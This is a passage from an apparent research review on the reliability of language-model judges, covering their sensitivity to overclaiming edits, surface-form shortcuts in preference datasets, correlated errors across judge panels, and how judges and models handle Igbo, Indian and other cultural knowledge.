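The judges responded to content, on average changing their verdict nearly six times as often after meaningful edits as after harmless ones. But Llama 4 Scout, which tied for the steadiest, missed nine in ten meaningful changes, so someone who chose a judge for its steadiness could easily have picked one that missed most changes in content.

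These are all small or cheap models, and the best did six times as well as the worst, so larger models might do considerably better. A judge may also detect a change without its score crossing the cut-off, which would make R an underestimate.

Hu and colleagues tested both invariance and sensitivity in a 2024 experiment, so Chen and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that, to their knowledge, earlier work on judges had tested only invariance. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests from the research organisation RAND that also covers both. The tests reformat and paraphrase responses, and also rewrite them so that the correct label flips. None of the four judges tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' new contribution is to measure sensitivity at a fixed level of invariance. Without this, a high R might only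 mean that a judge reacts to any change.

### Wider claims and stronger claims

Chen and colleagues' edits all create overclaiming, in which a scientific statement goes further than its evidence. A statement can do this by covering more cases (scope) or by making a stronger claim about the same cases (strength). The table shows five of their seven kinds of edit applied to an invented sentence: "Taken daily, the drug may reduce pain in some adults with arthritis." It also shows the share of edits of each kind after which the judges changed their verdict.

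| Edit | Effect on the claim | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| "some adults" becomes "all adults" | Wider | 44.5% |
| "arthritis" becomes "chronic pain" | Wider | 29.9% |
| "Taken daily" disappears | Stronger | 37.9% |
| "reduce" becomes "greatly reduce" | Stronger | 23.5% |
| "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | Stronger | 21.0% |

Averaged over all seven kinds of edit, the judges caught 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that strengthened it. Every judge caught more of the widening edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. Detection rates for the two groups overlap, since the judges caught a missing condition more often than a wider population. The split between scope and strength is therefore a tendency, and Chen and colleagues found that another grouping of the edits fitted somewhat better.

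The judges were worst at noticing when the word "may" had been deleted. This weakness matters when evaluating fluent text because removing hedges is an easy way to make prose sound confident. The crowd workers in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's experiment also reported the fewest factual errors in answers with an authoritative tone.

Overclaiming is only one kind of content fault. The two versions of each sentence describe the same finding and differ only in how far they go beyond it. A judge that misses a deleted "may" could still catch a wrong date or an invented custom, so R = 0.319 does not estimate how often judges notice factual errors in general.

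### How a good agreement score can hide the fault

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its choices with the labels in a public dataset, which record the better answer in each pair. Chen and colleagues tested how many of those labels a program could predict using only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting, short strings of characters and the number of hedging words. They examined five public datasets, four of which consist of pairs. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

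| Label set | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (people's votes on chatbot answers) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

A judge that evaluated answers only by their form could agree with two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench. Its developers might see that as a modest success, although the judge would not have assessed the answers' content.

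RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove surface cues such as length. Its designers tried to keep the preferred answers from being longer than the rejected ones, so that a judge couldn't succeed by favouring longer answers. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench does better because its designers wrote each answer in three styles and compared them in every combination, so style is little help in identifying the right answer.

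However, surface cues alone can't explain the best judges' scores. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% of RewardBench's labels, far above the 62.4% that can be matched from form alone, so it must have used the content in many cases. The gap is smaller on MT-Bench, about 85% against 67%.

Even near-perfect agreement with a dataset's labels shows only how well a judge handles the kinds of differences in that dataset. If no pair differs only by a hedge or a missing condition, a judge can match every label while being unable to detect such differences.

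### When several judges agree

Using several judges from different companies fails as a safeguard if they all respond to the same surface cues, even though they are unlikely to share one company's quirks. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that this shared response to surface cues is common. They had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts that 32 models wrote for 100 writing tasks, at 11 settings of temperature, which controls randomness.

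The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99, but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72. The rankings agreed more closely because averaging over 100 tasks cancels many disagreements, and because the models were easy to rank, ranging from raw ones that wrote incoherently to some of the best open models. A leaderboard can therefore be stable while the scores of individual texts, which developers may use to train models, are much less stable.

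One task was to write an investment pitch for an education start-up in China. The pitch forecast fast growth from after-school tutoring, which the Chinese government had banned companies from running for profit in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its formatting, professional tone and growth figures. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down background knowledge of the field, consider its likely biases and draw up a rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 because of the ban and some inconsistent sums, and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

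Claude evidently had the information about the ban all along but hadn't applied it. Unlike crowd workers, who often approve false answers because they lack the knowledge to reject them, a model judge may have the relevant information and not use it when scoring. Prompting for that information doesn't always fix the problem, since Gemini's score stayed the same.

The new procedure lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 on the other's. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement came from shared surface cues such as fluency, formatting and confident tone. In another experiment, agreement was only about 0.24 when judges wrote entirely separate rubrics. Giving them the same five dimension names (content, style, structure, language and creativity) raised it to 0.54 for one model's texts and 0.70 for the other's.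 Song and colleagues estimate that this shared structure accounts for 62% of the agreement.

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. Judges given different rubrics score different things, so they would agree less even if each judged content perfectly. The experiment also had no human scores to show which procedure was more accurate. The pitch is a convincing example of judges agreeing for superficial reasons, but the drop in agreement doesn't show how common such cases are.

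An experiment on formatting gives better evidence that judges share a surface cue. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. Four of five judges, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, strongly preferred the markdown version, while GPT-4o was closer to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the content was identical, so the judges' agreement must have come from the presentation.

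Judges can share errors for other reasons too, such as similar training data or questions that are hard for every model. Whatever the cause, shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. If more judges were added at the same correlation, the effective number would approach 1/0.21, or about 4.8, so even a thousand would provide less evidence than five independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up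 to 28% of comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another when the evidence didn't support it.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), model judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which show two versions of something to different users. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real results. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), averaging two judges' scores was enough to reach the human benchmark for scoring task quality, but no number of judges was enough on two subjective rubrics.

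### What has changed in the newest judges

The best-known biases of model judges have shrunk. Early judges often favoured the first or the longer answer. Lukassen and colleagues compared two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts beyond chance, but at most 6% for any of the newer ones.

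In MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They caution that they used a single prompt and a single measure, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The correlation is surprisingly low, given that surface form predicts two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench and the judges agree with most of those votes. Either length is not one of the features that predict the votes, or the measure missed its effect.

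Judges may now reward useful detail and penalize filler, which could leave them with no overall preference for length. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five newer judges turned against it more often than chance would explain, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. Rewarding detail and penalizing filler would be an improvement, although a judge that rejects the better answer because of some padding is still basing its choice on wording.

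Tone still affects the newest judges as much as the older ones. Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed their verdicts, and so did attaching a fake citation to the better answer. Across the tests that added padding or emotion, average accuracy fell from 94% to 77% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 97% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A new type of judge that returns a probability instead of text costs far less but was more easily swayed. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical judge of this type from 99% to 42%.

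These drops are less worrying than they look because both answers in each of those pairs were factually correct. The "better" answer was only clearer and more coherent, and an angry or tearful rewrite may well have made it less clear. The same rewrites tended to change every judge's verdict, which could mean that the judges share a bias or that those rewrites made the answer worse. The test shows that wording still affects verdicts, but it doesn't show that the newest judges accept well-written false answers.

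Testing whether polish hides errors requires answers that differ in accuracy. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,092 correct answers with copies that contained one planted error, then made polished and padded versions of the pairs. Most of the seven judges, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, chose correctly more than 90% of the time under most conditions. So polish no longer misleads a good judge very often on ordinary planted errors.

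The judges did much worse on 139 pairs in which another model had deliberately made the errors subtle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 76.3% correct overall and 80.8% when the error was an invented fact. When the flawed answer left out an important qualification, it scored 36.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only 30 pairs tested omissions, so that figure could easily be off by 15 points in either direction. Still, GPT-3.5 hardly reacted to a deleted sentence, and the seven small judges were worst at noticing a deleted hedge. Judges of several generations have had trouble noticing omissions, which is a serious weakness for detecting thin content.

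Model judges can detect faults well when they look for specific, serious ones. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority of six judges caught 87% of the faults that researchers had planted in the actions of medical AI agents. Adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The faults were wrong or missing actions, such as a skipped laboratory check, so the result may not apply to false statements in an essay.

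Even a judge that finds an error may not lower the score enough. Wu and Aji (2023) saw this in GPT-4's written justifications, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports it in newer judges grading people's mathematical solutions. In two of its cases, the judge identified the student's key mistake but still gave more marks than the expert did. Judges tended to be lenient when a solution seemed to be on the right track or ended with the right answer, while the experts required the steps in the rubric.

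## Fluent answers with little cultural knowledge: the Igbo benchmark and related studies

Answers to questions about a particular culture are hard to score because few people outside the culture can check them, and a model judge may also lack the knowledge to do so. Igbo has about 30 million speakers. CAB-Igbo, the benchmark by Uzor and colleagues, scores a model's knowledge of Igbo culture separately from how well it writes.

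### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 296 questions about family, festivals and religion, food, funerals, proverbs and social customs. The researchers drew them from community sources, and native speakers checked each one. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. Another asks why a family may bury a child without mourning rites. The answer depends on knowing about the *ogbanje*, a spirit child believed to die and be reborn repeatedly to the same mother.

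Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version. The multiple-choice version has one right answer and three wrong ones, each based on a particular misunderstanding, such as reading the custom through Western assumptions or replacing it with a Yoruba or Hausa one. The open version asks for an explanation in two to four sentences. Uzor and colleagues first wrote both the questions and the instructions in English, then used Igbo questions with English instructions, and finally used Igbo for both.

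Eight models answered the benchmark's questions. A linguist who is a native speaker scored 1,415 open answers to 59 of the questions, about 20% of the benchmark, without knowing which model had written each one. The benchmark has two content dimensions, epistemic fidelity (truth) and representational richness (depth, not elaborate wording), and two others, linguistic quality and pragmatic proficiency (fit).

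### High marks for language, almost none for knowledge

The table shows each model's average scores over the three language conditions. The linguist gave every answer the same score on both content dimensions, so one column covers both. The last column is the sum of the two content scores divided by the total. For GPT-4o mini, that is (0.062 + 0.062) / 3.147, or about 4%.

| Model | Each content dimension | Linguistic quality | Pragmatic proficiency | Total out of 8 | Share from content |
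|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.53 | 1.99 | 1.26 | 4.32 | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 3.15 | 4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | 1.94 | 1.01 | 3.09 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 1.93 | 0.98 | 3.04 | 4% |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 0.10 | 1.74 | 0.92 | 2.86 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.70 | 2.13 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1% |

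A fluent answer that partly fits the situation but contains no correct knowledge would score 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The models ranked second to fifth average almost exactly 3. They got nearly all their points for language and fit, but someone who saw only their totals might conclude that they knew over a third of the material tested.

The totals also make the best model's lead look smaller than it is. Gemini's total is 37% higher than GPT-4o mini's, but its content scores are more than eight times as high. AfriqueQwen, which its developers trained specifically on African languages, did slightly better on content than the other mid-ranked models, but the difference of 0.04 amounts to only a few answers.

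### A proverb with a Western meaning

One question concerns the proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke", which teaches that people share resources first by extended family and only then by nuclear family. One wrong option is that everyone must get an equal individual portion, whatever their place in the family. Uzor and colleagues wrote this option as an example of a Western default rather than taking it from a model's output.

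The wrong reading is grammatical and clear, and it sounds like a lesson a proverb might teach. A reader who grew up dividing things equally may find it more natural than the real meaning. But it treats the individual as the unit of sharing, while the proverb starts from the extended family. As an open answer, it would probably score 2 for language, 1 for fit and 0 for content. That total of 3 is the same as the mid-ranked models' average.

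Models also made this kind of mistake when writing their own answers. Among the English answers, Western defaults were the third most common error, after invented information and shallow description.

### Choosing the right answer and explaining it

On the 59 questions with scored open answers, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

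Blind guessing can't account for this. If GPT-4o mini knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, then

0.87 = k + (1 − k)/4,

which gives k ≈ 0.83, still far above 2.3%. However, a model can often do better than guess blindly. The wrong reading of the proverb demands that people "strictly" divide resources to promote "absolute egalitarianism", and such extreme wording is a hint to test-takers from any culture. On the full set of English questions, seven of the eight models chose correctly at least 96% of the time, including the two smallest. (The exception, GPT-OSS 20B, often ran out of its allotted length before answering.) When even small models score that high, the options are probably giving some answers away.

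The open scores may also make the gap look too wide. GPT-4o mini's average implies that the linguist gave a 2 to four of its 177 answers, a 1 to three and a 0 to the other 170. Gemini got 46 twos and only two ones. A score of 1 is for partly accurate or surface-level answers, which ought to be fairly common. Under the guidelines, the linguist also had to choose the lower score when in doubt. A more lenient rater might have given the same answers considerably higher scores, but with only one rater there is no way to tell. The gap is so large that strict marking probably doesn't explain all of it, but its exact size depends on one person's standards.

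Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) asked 18 open models to name figures from ten mythologies, such as the supreme sky god in Finnish mythology. On average, the models chose the right name from ten options 67% of the time but produced it unaided only 26% of the time. So a model that picks the right option may have knowledge that it fails to use when writing the answer itself.

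Their answer key probably widens the gap, though. It lists Thor as the supreme sky god of Norse mythology, but they note in the paper that the chief sky god is Odin. A model that answers "Odin" is marked wrong on the open question, but it would still pick Thor from a list in which he is the only Norse god.

### Missing knowledge in English as well as Igbo

The two formats suggest different reasons for the models' poor results. In multiple choice, the main obstacle seems to be the Igbo language. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.0% when everything was in English to 46.1% when everything was in Igbo, which suggests that it has the cultural knowledge but processes Igbo poorly.

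The open answers suggest that most models lacked the knowledge even in English. Uzor and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions in English and in Igbo, keeping the instructions in English. Content scores did not change significantly for six of the eight models, but linguistic quality fell significantly for five. The annotator's main verdict on 93% of the all-English answers was that the model had made things up, so translation cannot be the main cause of the invention.

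However, scores near zero can hardly fall further. Llama 3 8B Lite averaged 0.02 on each content dimension in English. In Igbo its answers broke down completely and its total fell from 3.03 to 0, yet this counts as "no significant change" in cultural knowledge. The comparison shows that the knowledge was already missing in English, but it does not establish that a model keeps whatever knowledge it has when it switches to Igbo.

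Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model with much to lose, did better in Igbo. Its score on each content dimension rose from 0.24 with everything in English to 0.58 with Igbo questions and 0.78 with everything in Igbo. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, offer a possible explanation. They tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. To separate cultural knowledge from general skill in a language, they calculated

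local knowledge advantage = (local − English ability on cultural questions) − (local − English ability on general questions).

For Telugu and Nepali, the models did slightly worse in the local language on cultural questions (−0.27 on the study's ability scale) but much worse on general ones (−1.22). The local language therefore had a relative advantage of 0.95 on cultural questions (−0.27 − (−1.22)). This advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The local language seems to give models better access to local knowledge, but their poor command of the language often cancels the benefit. Gemini may have been good enough at Igbo to show the benefit, but this is a guess, because none of the study's 13 languages is mainly African, although Arabic is widely used in North Africa.

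### The linguist and the model judge

Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other seven models' open answers. They left out its own answers so that it could not favour itself. The table compares its scores with the linguist's for the same 1,238 answers. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

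| Dimension | Linguist's average | Judge's average | Identical scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | 0.05 | 0.57 | 59.8% | 0.112 |
| Representational richness | 0.05 | 0.51 | 59.9% | 0.100 |
| Linguistic quality | 1.49 | 1.58 | 90.9% | 0.833 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | 0.77 | 1.56 | 22.1% | 0.261 |

The judge agreed closely with the linguist about language but gave about ten times as many points for knowledge. On pragmatic proficiency, the two ranked the answers similarly (a correlation of 0.88), although the judge's scores were about 0.8 points higher. On epistemic fidelity, the judge scored GPT-OSS 120B highest, with an average of 1.11, while the linguist gave the same model 0.07.

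Kappa can be misleadingly low when one rater gives nearly every answer the same score, as the linguist did for content, but Gemini's raw agreement with the linguist was also low, at 60%. The linguist's average of 0.05 for epistemic fidelity means that at least 94% of the answers got 0. Giving every answer 0 without reading it would therefore have matched the linguist's scores at least 94% of the time.

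Gemini probably lacked the knowledge to grade these answers, since its own explanations were fully correct for only 26% of the same questions. The linguist's strictness may also account for some of the disagreement. Uzor and colleagues plan to have two people score 100 to 200 of the items to separate the two causes.

The high agreement on language may not carry over to other settings, because many of the Igbo answers had collapsed into endless repetition, which any judge can recognize as bad writing. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The judges' scores correlated moderately with the speakers' for grammar (0.46) and coherence (0.33), but not significantly for language correctness (0.16). On that criterion, the judges preferred GPT-2,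 a model from 2019, to a much newer Russian model that the native speakers rated higher.

### Regional models and Indian essays

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones and found that the Indian models did no better. On ten questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, the average American's answers were closer to the average Indian's than any of the Indian models' answers were under the standard prompt.

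Regional training sometimes made models less accurate. Sarvam-M, the best of the Indian models, is a version of the French model Mistral 3.1 with further training on Indian languages. The original model got 61% of the questions about Indian etiquette right when told only the country, and Sarvam-M got 35%. For instance, Sarvam-M approved of a guest passing the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians would consider disrespectful. There were just 29 such questions, but the drop is large. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, much of which developers had machine-translated from English. A model can learn to write Hindi from such data without learning much about India.

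They also had 115 Indians write short essays about their favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some got suggestions from GPT-4o, some from Sarvam-M, and others wrote unaided. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant was writing about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, as if it were the Fourth of July. It also wrote "naan bread", although naan already means bread.

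When the prompt stated that the writer was Indian, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions were as generic as before. They used rich language, such as "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite", without cultural grounding. Evaluators who checked only for Indian dishes and festivals would have rated the suggestions a complete success.

Giving models a persona didn't reliably help on CAB-Igbo either. Uzor and colleagues asked them to answer as, for example, a professor or a widowed woman from one of two Igbo states. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by 10.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, fell by 5.5 for AfriqueQwen, and hardly changed for Gemini. The researchers didn't test personas on the open questions.

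### Looking the culture up

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested whether web search could supply cultural knowledge that Gemini 1.5 Flash lacked. Search raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. For example, when asked for the country's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

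The researchers then turned ten questions into requests for stories set in each of ten countries. Nine people from each country rated the stories from 0 to 4 on how culturally informed they were. Search made no significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.827), and neither did a purpose-built database of cultural facts. On a separate test, search made the model more likely to guess people's nationality from stereotypes.

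Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture is different from writing like someone who has lived in it. They may well be right, but their results have another possible explanation. With search switched on, the model sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story, and raters marked it down for that. Search did add detail to some stories. Asked about a shared meal in Mexico, the model named many specific dishes and games with search, and wrote something far more generic without it. Search may have improved the content of the stories but weakened the storytelling, and a single rating of "how culturally informed" a story is can't separate the two effects.

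### Newer models

Most of the models in CAB-Igbo date from 2024 or 2025, and several were small even then. Newer models still do very well on multiple-choice questions about Nigerian cultures. In *AfriNORM*, Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 65 questions about Yoruba norms and taboos, and it got 98.5% right in English and 89.2% in Yoruba. They didn't ask for open answers, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 could explain the norms it recognised.

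*CultureForest* (2026) covers 53 countries and regions and tests models on the same scenarios in several formats. GPT-5.2 chose the appropriate behaviour from four options 92% of the time, but when it had to judge each option separately, it got all four right only 53% of the time. Part of this drop comes from requiring four correct judgements instead of one. A model that judges single options correctly 85% of the time would get all four right about 0.85⁴ = 52% of the time if its errors were independent. Comparing options still seems to help, because a model can find the best one without knowing whether the others are acceptable.

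When GPT-5.2 had to describe appropriate behaviour without a list of options, it followed strict norms 66% of the time, broke them 0.5% of the time and otherwise didn't address them, according to a small model trained to check the answers. Its answers therefore left norms out far more often than they broke them, whereas most of the Igbo answers contained invented information. Better models may explain some of this difference. The questions may too, because vague, polite advice about how to behave at a dinner rarely breaks a norm, while a vague account of what a five-part kola nut means is wrong.

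Newer models still get many cultural facts wrong when asked open questions with one short, checkable answer. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models 1,064 such questions in 11 languages, none of them native to sub-Saharan Africa. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 67.9% correct. GPT-5.5 got 55.1% right and 43.2% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 39.5% right but declined 38.8% of the time, so it gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5. The researchers also measured some models' confidence. When these models claimed to be more than 90% sure, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Web search added four to five points for GPT-5.2 and nothing for DeepSeek V3.2.

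These percentages probably understate how well the models would do on everyday cultural questions, because the researchers tested draft questions on GPT-5 and two other models and revised or replaced some that proved easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked all the answers, including its own. Unlike the judge of the Igbo answers, it didn't need cultural knowledge, because it was given the correct answer each time and only had to check for a match.

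## Whether model judges notice cultural errors

The model that graded answers about Igbo culture scored them much higher for knowledge than a native-speaking linguist did. That comparison involved only one linguist and one model, which is now old. Other studies have tested newer model judges on more cultures, and agreement with local raters ranged from very close to almost none.

### Thin and thick errors

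Some cultural errors are factual mistakes that anyone can look up, but others involve no false statement. For example, a story set in Bangladesh might put its hero in a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall, so the scene reads as if an outsider had written it.

*JuICE* (2026) is a benchmark from researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia. It calls checkable mistakes "thin" errors and mistakes of meaning, fit or emphasis "thick" errors. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularised these terms, which he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a person closing one eye gives only the movement, while a thick one explains whether it was a twitch or a wink. The table shows the benchmark's five kinds of cultural error.

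| Kind of error | Type | Example | A local reader's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Thin | Universitas Gadjah Mada offers a bachelor's degree in environmental science | It has no such degree |
| Incoherence | Thick | A pizza cone has a filling of *capcay* | *Capcay* is a saucy stir-fry that would soak the dough |
| Specificity | Thick | "Religious activities" and *pengajian* mean the same thing | *Pengajian* is Islamic study, and Indonesia recognises six religions |
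| Connotation | Thick | The scent of jasmine promises peace | In Java, a sudden smell of jasmine suggests death or a spirit |
| Missingness | Thick | A fan in a Seoul sports bar grips a soda during a big match | Fans there normally drink beer with their chicken |

Language errors can also be thin, such as a misspelling, or thick, such as cheering on Korean students with the English phrase "Nailed it!", which may not sound encouraging to them.

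The boundary between thin and thick errors is blurry. Another of the benchmark's examples of missingness is a list of Indonesia's minority religions that leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism, an omission anyone could check. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified most of the errors, and on a sample of 191 its labels agreed only moderately with people's (a kappa of 0.56), about as well as people agreed with each other (0.59). Comparisons between the two types are therefore approximate.

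### How JuICE tests a judge

The researchers had three models write 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and advice. Each response concerned the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh and was in English or that country's main language. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple errors wouldn't dominate the results.

Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked the passages in each response that seemed wrong. An error entered the final set only if every person who checked it agreed it was wrong. The set contains 7,470 errors, of which 40.5% are thick.

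A judge taking the test reads each response and marks the passages it considers wrong. A mark counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a known error:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage

The overlap must exceed 0.2. If the known error is "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace" and the judge marks only "The scent of jasmine", the overlap is 4/9, or 0.44, which is enough. The rule doesn't check whether the judge marked the text for the right reason.

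Three numbers summarise the result:

precision = correct marks / all the judge's marks

recall = known errors found / all known errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A judge that marked nearly everything would have high recall but low precision, and one that marked only a single obvious mistake would have the reverse. The table shows seven of the judges.

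| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Even the best judge missed 45% of the errors, and more than half of the errors it flagged matched no known error. Some of those flags were probably right, though, because the set leaves out errors that the annotators overlooked or disagreed about. Newer models may do better.

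People didn't find most of these errors unaided either. The final set has about seven errors per response, but each native speaker marked at most 2.26 on average. They recognised many of the others only after a model had pointed them out. An F1 of 0.51 is therefore well short of perfect, but it may not be poor compared with a single human reader's score.

Earlier Gemini and GPT models had also helped to compile the set, which may favour their successors. On the errors that people had found for themselves, the highest recall was 0.48. (F1 on those errors was at most 0.26, but that figure treats a judge as wrong when it finds a real error that only a model had marked.)

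In a second test, judges decided whether single sentences contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 found only 24% of the faulty sentences. It was right 85% of the time overall, but its other figures imply that about 82% of the sentences had no error, so a judge that approved every sentence would have done almost as well.

### Which errors the judges miss

Among the six best judges, recall ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for factual inaccuracies, from 0.25 to 0.55 for wrong connotations, and from 0.19 to 0.31 for missing context. The method may partly explain the low recall for missing context, because an omission has no obvious place to mark, and a judge could notice it but mark the wrong words. However, recall for missing context was just as low on the sentence test, which is less sensitive to this problem. Judges have also missed omissions in tests unrelated to culture.

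The difference is smaller for thick errors in general. Averaged over 14 judges, recall was 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the country and language. *JuICE* also reports that thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found but only 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found. However, Gemini marked more than twice as many errors per response as people did, so it probably found more thick errors than a typical annotator. Judges can notice thick errors, but they often miss the ones that local readers notice.

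The judges did worst on American texts, which suggests that ignorance of distant cultures isn't their main problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.30 on texts about the United States and 0.62 on Bengali texts about Bangladesh. The Bengali texts were full of simple language errors, which are easy to find, while the American texts had fewer errors and half of them were thick. Judges built for Korean or South-East Asian languages didn't beat the best general models, even on texts in those languages.

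The researchers suggest that obvious language errors in Bengali may have distracted the annotators from subtler cultural ones. Thick errors made up 69.7% of the errors people found in the American texts, compared with 36.1% in the Bengali ones. If so, smooth prose helps knowledgeable readers notice cultural errors, even though it misleads readers who can't check the content. But this is only a guess, because different people annotated each country's texts.

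Checking each claim against a source does not reliably catch cultural errors. One response described *han*, a Korean idea of collective grief, as part of mourning the dead. A program that checked claims with Google Search confirmed that *han* is a Korean concept of grief. Korean annotators still marked the passage as wrong, because *han* is a much broader, historical sorrow. In 2,122 sentences, the program found support for a claim in a passage that annotators had marked as culturally wrong. Its F1 was 0.12, lower than that of any judge in the table.

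Explaining thick errors to a judge helps it find more of them but also leads to more false alarms. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of every kind of error, its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 while its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall for thick cultural errors rose by about 12 points after similar guidance, but its overall F1 fell slightly. When Gemma saw only thin errors as examples, it found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories, so a prompt that illustrates only factual mistakes may do harm.

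### Stories about five African communities

In most evaluations, a judge gives a score instead of listing errors. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for short illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Seven models wrote the 199 stories. The 19 human raters came from five communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana of Mozambique. They scored stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural alignment, which here means how well a story fits the community's lived experience.

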